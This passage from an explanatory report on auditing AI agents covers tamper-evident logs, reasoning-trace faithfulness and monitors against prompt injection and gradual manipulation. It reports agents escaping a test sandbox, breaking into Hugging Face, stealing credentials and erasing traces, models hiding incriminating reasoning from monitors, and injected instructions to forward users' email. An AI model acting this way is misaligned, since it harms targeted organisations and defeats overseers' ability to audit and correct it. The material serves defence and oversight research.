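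Bindschaedler and colleagues timed their system on artificial sessions of up to 10,000 events, adding the parts of the recorder one at a time. The table gives the results for the longest sessions, in microseconds (millionths of a second).

| Recorder | Median time per event | Storage per event |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes |
| Structured fields in a compact format | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes |
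| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes |
| With a combined hash for every 100 events | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes |
| Full system | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes |

The full system reportedly adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event compared with keeping no log, or about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes compared with keeping a plain log. Roughly one event in a hundred takes about 30 milliseconds because the recorder also prepares and signs an entry for a public blockchain. Even that delay would be hard to notice next to the time a model takes to generate its next output.

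They also replayed 38 events from five real runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, and the full system took about 14 microseconds longer per event than a plain log. The sample is small and contains no approvals or delegated tasks. The storage figures come from small artificial events. A record containing the full text of emails and contracts would need far more than 512 bytes, and the resources needed to store and search that text may matter more than the time needed to write it.

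Structured fields made specific records easier to find. In one test, the researchers planted an attack and searched for the safety check that had evaluated a destructive command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. The advantage would probably be smaller in practice, because the researchers wrote both the scenarios and the queries and compared their system with a simple log instead of a commercial tool.

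### Protecting the record with a hash chain

An attacker who can edit the log could rewrite record 2 so that the treasury procedure seems to come from the head of treasury. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and even a small change produces a completely different one. In practice, nobody can construct a second text with the same fingerprint.

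Each record's hash depends on the record itself and on the previous hash:

$$H_i = \mathrm{hash}(H_{i-1}, \text{record}_i)$$

Here $H_{i-1}$ is the hash of the previous record, and $H_0$ is a fixed starting value. Each hash is an input to the next, so the last hash depends on every record before it. The table shows a chain of three records with invented hashes, shortened to four characters.

| Record | Original hash | Hash after an edit to record 1 |
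|---|---|---|
| 1. User 27 mentions a treasury procedure | 7c1e | e52f |
| 2. The agent agrees to the exception | a940 | 61d8 |
| 3. The agent saves the exception as a note | 03bd | f77a |

If the attacker changes "User 27" to "Head of treasury" in record 1 and leaves everything else alone, an auditor who recalculates the first hash gets e52f, which doesn't match the stored 7c1e. The attacker could replace all three stored hashes with the new ones, and the log would then be consistent again. But if the auditor has a copy of the original last hash, 03bd, it won't match the new last hash, f77a. The chain therefore protects the log only if someone keeps a recent hash where the attacker can't change it.

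Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A chain alone detected every change in the order of events and 90% of edits and deletions. It missed edits and deletions of the last event, because no later event depended on it.

Combining the hashes of each batch of 100 events closed this gap. The recorder hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. The resulting structure, called a Merkle tree, also lets an auditor confirm that one event belongs to the log without reading the others, which helps when the rest is confidential. With the tree, the system detected all edits, deletions and reorderings and raised no false alarms.

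It couldn't detect a fork, in which someone keeps two complete, internally consistent versions of the log and shows each to a different person. To detect forks, the full system publishes the combined hashes on a public blockchain, where everyone sees the same ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that this costs \$2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network and \$6,885 on the main Ethereum network. A blockchain is useful when two companies are in dispute and had not agreed beforehand on who would keep the hashes. For a company's internal audits, the researchers think a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough.

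The stored records can also expose invented histories like those in STAC. If the harness stores each message as the agent receives or writes it, an invented agreement will have no matching record.

A hash chain preserves whatever the recorder writes, true or false. If the attacker uses the head of treasury's stolen account, record 1 names the wrong person, and the chain preserves that error. The recorder also can't record an action it never receives, such as a payment through a tool that bypasses it. Once attackers control the computer that writes the log, they can add false records with valid hashes, but the earlier records remain reliable if their hashes are stored elsewhere.

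All the records in the original accounts-payable example could be accurate and complete. The hash chain would then detect nothing, because the attacker manipulated the agent and did not alter the log. A monitor still has to read the records and recognise the manipulation.

### Standards and legal duties

Companies that use several agents and tools need records in a common format. OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for collecting such records from software. It represents each operation as a span with a start, an end and attributes. Related spans share a trace identifier, so an engineer can follow one request through several programs. AgentTrace exports its events as OpenTelemetry spans, so operators can view them in the tools they already use for other software.

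OpenTelemetry also has conventions for generative AI, which give common names to details such as the model, the tool and the number of tokens. Common names make it easier for one monitor to read logs from different agents, but they don't establish that a log is complete or unaltered. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that current monitoring tools, including OpenTelemetry spans, assume that the operator is cooperative and can edit its own logs.

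The EU AI Act's *Article 12* will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how the systems functioned. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in the high-risk fields listed in Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says that these fields include employment, education and access to essential services, and that the date for AI systems built into regulated products is 2 August 2028. Article 19, which requires providers to retain the logs, also applies to the Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including log retention and monitoring requirement*.

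Most agents probably fall outside these rules. Surapani and colleagues stress that working in a listed field doesn't automatically make a system high-risk, since the Act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks. Paying suppliers' invoices doesn't appear to be a listed use. Where the Act applies, it requires traceability but leaves the technical design to the provider. It doesn't require a hash chain, and a provider could comply with a log that is poorly suited to detecting gradual manipulation.

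An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to more detailed guidance, with ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One is auditability, which means that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during a task and afterwards. Under this principle, developers should record inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected and the influence of retrieved information on its decisions. Companies that use the agents should protect the logs and set up alerts based on them. When several agents work together, whoever runs the system that coordinates them should keep their records consistent.

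The guidance is voluntary, and parts of it are hard to implement. It recommends recording reasoning traces, which some providers may not let customers store. Recording the influence of retrieved information is even harder, because the harness can log what the model read but not what changed its decision.

### What logs recovered after the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills. The incident is a rare public example of investigators reconstructing a long series of agent actions from logs, although nobody is known to have manipulated the agents' context.

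Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the intrusion. Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Much of the evidence came from the attackers' side. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside server they had used as their base. Investigators then matched the commands in those logs with entries in the company's own systems. Agreement between separately kept logs is strong evidence, because a forger would have to change both in the same way.

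According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline from the logs, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company. Operators who plan to use a model to investigate agent logs should test beforehand whether its safety filters block them.

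The reconstruction shows how the agents' work developed. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions per day:

| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the test environment and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Exploring the target |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Moving through Hugging Face's servers and network |
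| 12 July | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, securing continued access and cleaning up |

Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, but that together they gradually opened a path into the company. A log of only the successful actions would have lost most of this history. Adrien Carreira, one of the Hugging Face employees who wrote the reconstruction, told Fortune that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud service with a setting that simulates the action without performing it. A log of the command names without their arguments would have made it look as if the agents were trying to destroy things.

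The logs were less informative about motive. Hugging Face infers that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem to be related to such tests, which fits that explanation. Records of what the agents had read and reasoned before each step would have been more direct evidence.

The agents also tried to remove traces of their work, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation based on public information. This is a practical reason to send each record, before the action runs, to a system the agent can't change.

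Good logs are of limited use if nobody connects them. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know which model had carried it out. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) shows that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day without realising that its own agents were responsible. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help revoking Hugging Face credentials that it had found in a separate investigation. OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident only when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them.

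## What a recorded reasoning trace can and cannot prove

In the accounts-payable example, the agent wrote in its reasoning trace at turn 5 that the invoice was urgent, so the treasury procedure applied and a call-back was unnecessary. This may not be the true explanation of the payment. A complete log can establish what the agent read and what it wrote as its reasoning, but not what caused it to pay.

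### Why the log doesn't show the cause

The false treasury procedure was in the agent's context, but the agent might have paid the invoice without it. Perhaps the model tends to pay any invoice that a user calls urgent, and would have written a different justification.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a log that may show that an agent read a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. A decision to skip a check is harder to trace because, unlike an address, it leaves no string that an investigator can search for in the log.

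The order of events doesn't prove which message caused the payment either. AlSayyad and colleagues list causality among the properties of AgentTrace's records, but they mean that the records preserve the order of events. That order rules out anything that arrived after the payment, but any earlier message could have caused it.

The trace would show the cause if it were faithful, meaning that it recorded the influences that changed the model's output. Geng and colleagues found that stated beliefs and behaviour can change separately, which is one reason to doubt that the trace is faithful. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that an agent's stated plans and reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications that didn't determine what it did.

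### How often traces admit an influence

Researchers test whether a reasoning trace is faithful by planting an influence and checking whether the trace mentions it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%.

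Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports these figures and extends the experiment to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size barely predicted its rate.

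Two of the hints resemble steps in the accounts-payable attack. One is a statement that the model gave the same answer in an earlier conversation, much like the agreement from turn 3. Traces acknowledged this hint in only 35.5% of cases, the lowest rate for any hint that added text. The other is an expert's opinion, which is closer to the claim about a treasury procedure, and traces acknowledged it in 53.9% of cases. The rate was 79.4% for a hint presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers. Traces may therefore be least informative about precedent, which gradual manipulation can exploit.

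However, these rates depend heavily on the counting method. Young also used a looser method that accepted any trace containing telltale words and sent the rest to three other judge models. It produced rates of 68.6% for the earlier answer and 97.3% for the expert. Most traces apparently mentioned the expert, but the stricter judge often found that the written reasoning didn't depend on the expert's opinion. Even a mention is a useful lead for an investigator. Some of the changed answers may also be due to chance, because Young ran each question only once without a hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, compared with 39% in Anthropic's, partly because Young's hints were more explicit. A rate from one test is therefore a poor guide to how often an accounts-payable agent would name what influenced it.

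A log that keeps only an agent's replies loses most of its acknowledgements of hints. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The prompt only asked the models to choose an answer, so they had little reason to discuss hints there, though Young suggests that they suppress the acknowledgement.

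Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute for a recorded trace. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a thought into the reasoning of three models as if the models had written it. For example, they asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and inserted a reason to leave out Einstein. Across 50 such questions, the expected item normally appeared in over 99% of answers, but in only 7% to 44% when the inserted thought gave a plausible reason to omit it.

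The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. Qwen3-235B gave the inserted reason in 70.9% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 35.3% and Qwen3-8B in 14.2%. When the inserted reason was blatantly hostile to humans, none of the models gave it in more than 18% of cases. Most of the other explanations sounded reasonable but were unrelated to the inserted thought. An investigator who asks the accounts-payable agent why it skipped the call-back could likewise get a reasonable-sounding answer that is wrong.

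### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

A trace can be useful without being completely faithful. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect the behaviour it is looking for by reading the trace. A trace that mentions the treasury procedure but leaves out the pressure of an urgent invoice is incomplete, but a monitor could still act on it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain from the model's computation to its trace to the monitor, with actions as a further link for agents, and argues that each link has its own limits.

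Korbak and colleagues argued in July 2025 that monitorability was valuable but developers could easily lose it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways this could happen. Training may penalise a model for reasoning that a monitor flags, or the reasoning may accidentally influence the grade for the final answer. Future models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

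In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which was lower at most output lengths.

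Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when tests instructed it to, but this does not show that it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. If the monitor that raised those flags relied on reasoning traces, Astra's lower monitorability could explain part of the drop.

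A gradually manipulated agent may have nothing to hide and may openly cite the false procedure it was given. But a model that writes less about its reasons would still give an investigator fewer leads.

### Why traces remain useful on hard tasks

A model can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each token. On a task with many dependent steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the trace contains part of the actual work. This is the main argument for continuing to rely on traces. Hao and colleagues provide some experimental support: they changed answers by changing the trace, so the trace affected the answers and did not merely explain decisions the model had already made.

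*Why2Speak* (2026) found a smaller effect in models that decide whether to intervene. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more of them. Much of the apparent effect therefore came from disturbing the format. Keeping the first half of the original reasoning moved decisions back towards those made with the full reasoning, so the content also had a modest influence.

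OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and thinks the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument that monitoring is reliable when a task requires chain-of-thought reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) directly disputes that argument.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests models that pass the text through the same layers several times before writing each token, which lets them compute more without writing more. Under normal conditions, the larger of the two small models had an average monitorability of about 75% with both four and eight passes. When the researchers told the models to conceal an influence or evade a monitor, monitorability fell with more passes on logic, science and engineering tasks but stayed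 fairly stable on five others. The case for relying on reasoning traces may therefore weaken if developers adopt such designs.

Even if the argument holds, it doesn't help much with turn 5. Once the context contains an exception for urgent invoices, applying it to an urgent invoice takes almost no reasoning, so a model could do it without writing anything down. A trace is better evidence when the task is long, such as planning how to combine data from several systems.

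For a simple decision, the trace is still useful as a list of premises to check. If it cites a treasury procedure to justify a payment, the harness can look for an approved document that contains the procedure, whether or not the procedure caused the payment. *Mind the GAP* (2026) also proposes flagging cases where the trace mentions a risk and the agent makes a forbidden tool call anyway. A trace that mentions no risk is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

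### Rerunning a decision without one segment

Counterfactual replay applies the removal test for false memories to any context segment, and measures how often the agent takes the same action with and without it. For action $a$, full context $c$ and segment $s$, the effect of the segment is:

$$\Delta_s = p(a \mid c) - p(a \mid c \text{ without } s)$$

The harness reuses the stored tool results and blocks any new tool calls, so no money moves during the test.

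Suppose that, a month after the attack, the false note leads the agent to pay an honest clerk's urgent invoice without a call-back. An investigator reruns the decision 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. The agent skips the call-back in 16 of the runs with the note and in one of the runs without it. The note raised the rate of skipped call-backs from 5% to 80%, an increase of 75 percentage points with a margin of error of about 20 points.

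The investigator should predict the new action before running the test. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) does this for reasoning steps, counting a test as successful only if the answer changes to a specific expected one. In the invented case, removing the note should make the agent ask for a call-back. If the agent instead refuses every payment, the gap in its context may have confused it. Replacing the false note with a neutral one of the same length would help rule this out, as the filler did in *Why2Speak*.

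Smaller effects take more runs to detect. Jeong and colleagues point out that agents vary from run to run and that stable estimates often require many repetitions. If removing a segment lowers the probability of the action from 80% to 70%, the investigator needs about 150 runs with the segment and 150 without it before the difference is twice its standard error. Testing 40 segments this way would take about 6,000 reruns, plus 150 with the full context.

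Several segments can also hide each other's influence, as duplicate memories can. In the original session, the claim from turn 2, the agreement and the note might each be enough to produce the payment, so removing only one might not prevent it. The table shows invented results for 50 reruns of turn 5 in each condition.

| Removed from the context | Payments without a call-back | Effect |
|---|---|---|
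| Nothing | 40 of 50 | – |
| Claim from turn 2 | 39 of 50 | 0.02 |
| Agreement from turn 3 | 38 of 50 | 0.04 |
| Note from turn 4 | 38 of 50 | 0.04 |
| All three | 2 of 50 | 0.76 |

Testing one segment at a time would suggest that none of them mattered. Testing every combination is impractical for long sessions, because 40 segments have more than a trillion combinations. Source links reduce the number of tests needed, because the investigator can use a single test to remove everything that traces back to user 27.

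Removing only the claim from turn 2 also leaves the agent agreeing to a procedure that nobody has mentioned. The investigator could instead restart the session at turn 2, but would then have to guess how the user would have replied to a different answer.

A large effect shows that a segment caused the action, but it doesn't show that anyone did anything wrong. If the head of treasury had sent a genuine exception, removing that message would also change the payment. The investigator still has to find out who had the authority to make the exception.

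### AgentSentry

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, use replay while the agent is running, to defend it against indirect prompt injection. Each time a tool returns new material, AgentSentry pauses before the agent's next action and compares up to four versions of the decision:

1. The user's request with the material as it arrived.
2. A fixed question in place of the request, asking whether the material tries to control the agent.
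3. The user's request with the suspected instructions removed from the material.
4. The fixed question with those instructions removed.

The comparison between versions 1 and 3 is the counterfactual replay described above. AgentSentry raises an alarm if removing the suspected instructions makes the agent's proposed action disappear and the fixed question also reveals an attempt at control. It can also raise one if the scores shift over three successive checks, or if the agent proposes a harmful action that an earlier check had linked to injected instructions. After an alarm, AgentSentry continues the task with the cleaned material instead of stopping the agent.

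In one test of AgentSentry, a user asks the agent to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contains hidden instructions to forward the user's email. The agent first proposes looking up a contact and creating the event. It still proposes both actions when the instructions are removed, so AgentSentry allows them. Next the agent proposes reading the unread email, which it doesn't propose when the instructions are removed, so AgentSentry blocks that action. The agent then finishes scheduling the lunch.

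The researchers tested three models on a version of the AgentDojo benchmark with 949 attack cases. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 26% to 39% of the time on average. With AgentSentry, no attack succeeded, and the system wrongly intervened in 2% to 5% of 97 harmless tasks. In the researchers' own comparison, CausalArmor, which also estimates the influence of context segments, let through 12% to 13% of attacks and intervened in 45% to 66% of harmless tasks.

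The results were worse for attacks that took longer to develop. In a separate test with sequences of 3 to 24 documents or other items, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded and AgentSentry intervened in 9 of 96 harmless tasks. Comparing successive checks mattered most for attacks in which the agent gradually collected too much data. Of 48 such attacks, 43 succeeded without the comparison and 7 succeeded with it.

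AgentSentry would probably not stop the original accounts-payable attack, because it treats the user's messages as trusted and checks only outside material for manipulation. It also checks for instructions, not false facts. In a test of attacks designed to defeat it, 19 worked without a defence, and 2 of those still worked against AgentSentry. Both supplied a false recipient as ordinary information. A wrong account number in a supplier's email could get through in the same way.

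The main tests run each version of a decision only once, with settings meant to make the output repeatable. A segment that raises the probability of a payment from 40% to 80% might therefore show no effect. On harmless tasks, the checks increased the average time from about 17 to 38 seconds and used 2.5 times as many tokens. An operator could reduce this overhead by checking only before risky actions such as payments, but would lose some of the gradual signals.

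### Hidden reasoning

Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning trace, or an encrypted copy that the harness can send back to the model but can't read. The operator can't tell whether a summary has left out the influence that mattered. Hao and colleagues excluded closed commercial models from their study because outsiders can't read these models' reasoning. Evidence about the most capable models therefore comes largely from the companies that sell them.

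A provider can read reasoning traces that its customers can't. OpenAI monitors full trajectories, including reasoning, when it uses Astra internally, and has added a similar system for customer sessions that use tools. But the provider doesn't know the accounts-payable rules unless the operator includes them in the prompt, and the operator has to rely on the provider to report a problem.

In counterfactual replay, an investigator removes a claim from the context and reruns the agent to see whether its action changes. This needs only the inputs and the resulting actions, so it works without a readable trace. However, encrypted reasoning from earlier turns can interfere if it stays in the context, because it may repeat the removed claim.

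### Personal data and retention

A log that can be used to replay an agent's run contains everything the agent read, including emails, contracts and bank details. If the agent searched a finance director's mailbox without permission, the log holds a second copy of the messages it read. Anyone who investigates the incident may see them, so the operator needs to control access to the log as strictly as access to the mailbox.

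Replacing names and account numbers with placeholders reduces the exposure. The harness should use the same placeholder for the same number, so that an investigator can still match the account in an email to the one in a payment. But a replay with placeholders may give a different result, because the model no longer sees the original text.

Deleting logs quickly protects privacy, but memory poisoning may take months to cause harm. If the operator deletes logs after 30 days and the agent uses a false note from its memory after 60, nobody can trace the note to its source. The operator could keep the source record for as long as the agent keeps the note, and delete unrelated material sooner. If the logs are in a hash chain, the harness can store the text separately and put only its hash in the chain, so that deleting the text doesn't break the chain.

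Storage is usually manageable. At about four bytes per token, 1,000 sessions a day with 40,000 tokens of new text each would produce around 58 gigabytes a year. Reading that much text is harder, and operators will often give the job to another model.

### Logs that mislead the reviewer

A model that reviews an agent's logs may read text written by an attacker. A logged email, for example, could contain instructions aimed at the reviewer, which has the same difficulty as the agent in separating instructions from data. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also describes how an attacker can steer an agent to a chosen conclusion through reasoning that looks coherent, without alerting classifiers trained to detect harmful output.

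In the accounts-payable case, the trace for turn 5 is calm and logical, and a reviewer that accepts its premise would approve the payment. The harness can ask the reviewer to judge the action from the original limits and the source of each claim before showing it the trace. The harness can also check some facts without a model, such as whether the phone system has a record of a call to the supplier.

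Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which may make it hard for people to understand and verify the oversight. An operator can test a reviewer by adding known cases of manipulation to the logs and counting how many it finds. Some should include a persuasive but false reasoning trace.

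## Detecting drift from the text of a session

Many monitors use only the text of a session, which includes the messages, the tool calls and sometimes the agent's reasoning. An operator can run such a monitor even without access to the model's internal state, as when the model belongs to another company. The simplest methods score one message at a time. More complex ones read the whole conversation, compare the agent's actions with its task, or estimate how soon the session will become unsafe.

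Most published results come from chat, where the harm is a dangerous answer. They are weaker evidence about agents, which can do harm through a routine tool call.

### Comparing each message with examples

Similarity scoring checks whether a message is closer in meaning to known attacks or to harmless messages. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in open-source software that decides which model should answer a request. An embedding model converts each message into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The operator supplies a set of harmful examples, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, and a set of harmless ones, such as questions about the weather.

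The contrastive score of a message $m$ is its similarity to the closest harmful example minus its similarity to the closest harmless one:

$$\delta(m) = \max_{j \in J} \mathrm{sim}(m, j) - \max_{b \in B} \mathrm{sim}(m, b)$$

Here $J$ is the set of harmful examples and $B$ is the set of harmless ones. A message with a similarity of 0.55 to $J$ and 0.40 to $B$ scores 0.15. When the operator turns on history checking, the software scores every user message in the conversation and raises an alarm if the highest score is at least 0.10, the default threshold.

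Liu and colleagues intend this method for slow attacks in which each message may score below the threshold but at least one turn escalates. It works only if the escalating turn itself reaches the 0.10 threshold, because the session's score is the highest score of any single message. If the five messages in the accounts-payable case scored −0.20, −0.05, 0.06, 0.02 and −0.10, the session would score 0.06 and raise no alarm. Taking the maximum also doesn't raise the first alarm any earlier than a filter that scores each message on arrival. It only keeps the alarm active afterwards.

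In a decomposition attack, no single message needs to resemble an attack. For instance, a request to correct a mistyped account number would probably score low. The guard models tested on DECOMPBENCH work differently, but they also labelled nearly all of the subtasks harmless.

The operator could add examples of people asking to skip a call-back, which might catch turn 3. But those examples would also raise the score of a new clerk who asks when call-backs are necessary, and they wouldn't help with the mistyped number. The method scores only user messages, so it can't detect manipulation through emails, web pages or stored notes. Its main advantage is speed. Checks of this type typically take 10 to 100 milliseconds, which makes the method a reasonable first filter for explicit attacks.

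### Classifying the whole conversation

To catch an attack spread over several messages, a monitor has to relate the messages to each other. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to do this for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. The researchers all work for Zscaler, a security company.

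The classifier reads the latest 24 turns of a chat, including the assistant's replies, and cuts each turn to 256 tokens (roughly 200 words). It encodes each turn separately, producing a summary of the turn and a representation of each token. A second, smaller network then compares the summaries and uses the representations of individual tokens for detail. The classifier outputs the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

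Encoding the turns separately saves a lot of computation. A standard transformer compares every token with every other token, so 24 turns of 256 tokens require 6,144², or about 38 million, comparisons per layer. Encoding each turn on its own requires 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, and the second network adds comparatively few.

Hu and colleagues tested the classifier on 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were attacks. It caught 92.1% of the attacks and flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest alternative they tested, caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%. They summarise each result with an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are correct) with the catch rate $R$:

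$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The classifier's F1 score is 0.9394, compared with a reported 0.8691 for Claude Opus 4.7. However, the model's reported precision (90.6%) and catch rate (78.3%) give an F1 score of only 0.84, so the real difference may be about 0.10 rather than 0.07.

The second network contributes much of this performance. When the researchers replaced it with a plain average of the turn summaries, the catch rate fell to 75.6% and the false-alarm rate rose to 4.6%. An average lets many harmless turns dilute a few suspicious ones.

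The classifier probably had an advantage over Claude Opus 4.7 in this comparison because it learned from 98,626 labelled conversations. The researchers removed test conversations that overlapped with the training set, but both sets include harmless conversations from the same public collections. More than half of the test attacks (3,211) are synthetic. If similar programs generated the training attacks, the classifier may have learned to recognise the style of those programs' text as well as the signs of an attack.

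Hu and colleagues don't break down their results by attack type, so the results give little evidence about how well the classifier detects decomposition attacks. The training data includes task splitting, but only one test source, with 94 conversations, is specifically described as dividing a harmful request into steps with harmless turns between them. A classifier could miss all 94 and still catch 98% of the attacks in the test.

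An agent's sessions could also exceed the input limits. A contract or long email would lose most of its text at the 256-token limit, and an attacker could ask unrelated questions until the false exception fell outside the 24-turn limit. Raising the limits would not be enough, because the training labels depend on whether the assistant wrote something harmful. A message confirming that an invoice has been paid is not harmful text, even if the money went to the wrong account. The operator would need training sessions labelled by what the agent's tool calls did.

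### Comparing the agent's actions with its task

Whether a payment is harmful depends on what the agent was supposed to do. AlignmentCheck, one of Meta's open-source security tools presented in *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), therefore checks whether an agent's steps still serve the user's stated objective. It gives the objective, the steps so far and a few worked examples to a language model, which needs no special training to make the judgment.

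In one example, a travel-planning agent reads a review page that contains hidden instructions to send the user's chat history to an outside server. When the agent starts to summarise that history, it is no longer planning a trip. AlignmentCheck should stop it at this point, before it sends anything.

AlignmentCheck was tested on stored AgentDojo runs of ten models. It read only the agent's own messages, which contained its reasoning, plans and tool calls. The tests also covered PromptGuard 2, a small classifier that scans user messages and tool results for explicit attack phrases.

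| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck prevented more attacks than PromptGuard 2 but interrupted more legitimate work. Completed tasks fell from 47.7% to 43.1%, which means that it wrongly flagged about one in ten of the harmless runs that succeeded without it. It is also much slower, because a large model has to read the agent's steps.

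These runs involve real tool calls, so they are more relevant to agents than chat results are. However, Chennabasappa and colleagues counted an attack as prevented if the alarm came at any point in the stored run, even after the harmful action, so 2.9% is the attack success rate an operator would get if every alarm came in time. The attacks also all used the same technique, inserting an explicit instruction into a tool result, so the test doesn't cover gradual manipulation.

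AlignmentCheck might approve the payment in the accounts-payable case, because the user asks the agent to change the bank details and pay, and the agent does exactly that. To detect the problem, the monitor would need to have the operator's call-back rule as part of the objective and give that rule priority over the user's request.

### Having the model assess the conversation before it replies

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train a chat model to look for manipulation before each of its own replies, so there is no separate monitor. (The similarly named TRACES is a different system, which reads a model's internal activations.) On every turn, the model goes through four steps:

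1. It lists signs of manipulation from a fixed set of 11, including claims of authority, gradual escalation and splitting a task into parts.
2. It writes a harmless and a hostile interpretation of what the user wants, and rates how plausible each one is from 1 to 10.
3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It answers normally if the score is 1 or 2, answers cautiously if it is 3, and declines if it is 4 or 5.

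On turn 3 of the accounts-payable case, the model might list a claim of authority and gradual escalation. Miah and colleagues have the model write both a harmless and a hostile interpretation so that it doesn't settle on one too early. Here, the harmless interpretation would be that a clerk is repeating a real treasury memo, and the hostile one that someone wants to remove a safeguard. A cautious answer could discuss urgent invoices without agreeing to the exception.

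They trained Llama 3.1 8B on conversations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had annotated with these steps, then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate assessments and appropriate replies. Across seven multi-turn attack methods, the average attack success rate fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. The best competing defence, STAIR, reduced it to 31.4%. For the two methods not in the training data, the rate fell from 80.8% to 20.0% and from 48.3% to 19.2%.

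A model could also lower its attack success rate by refusing every sensitive request. TRACE still fully answered 93.3% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, about the same as the original model, while STAIR answered only 53.1%.

During attacks, TRACE listed at least one sign of manipulation on 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, and it declined 76% of seventh-turn requests. It almost never listed signs in harmless conversations. Part of the increase is presumably due to requests becoming more openly harmful, so it doesn't show how well TRACE would detect an attack whose last step looks routine.

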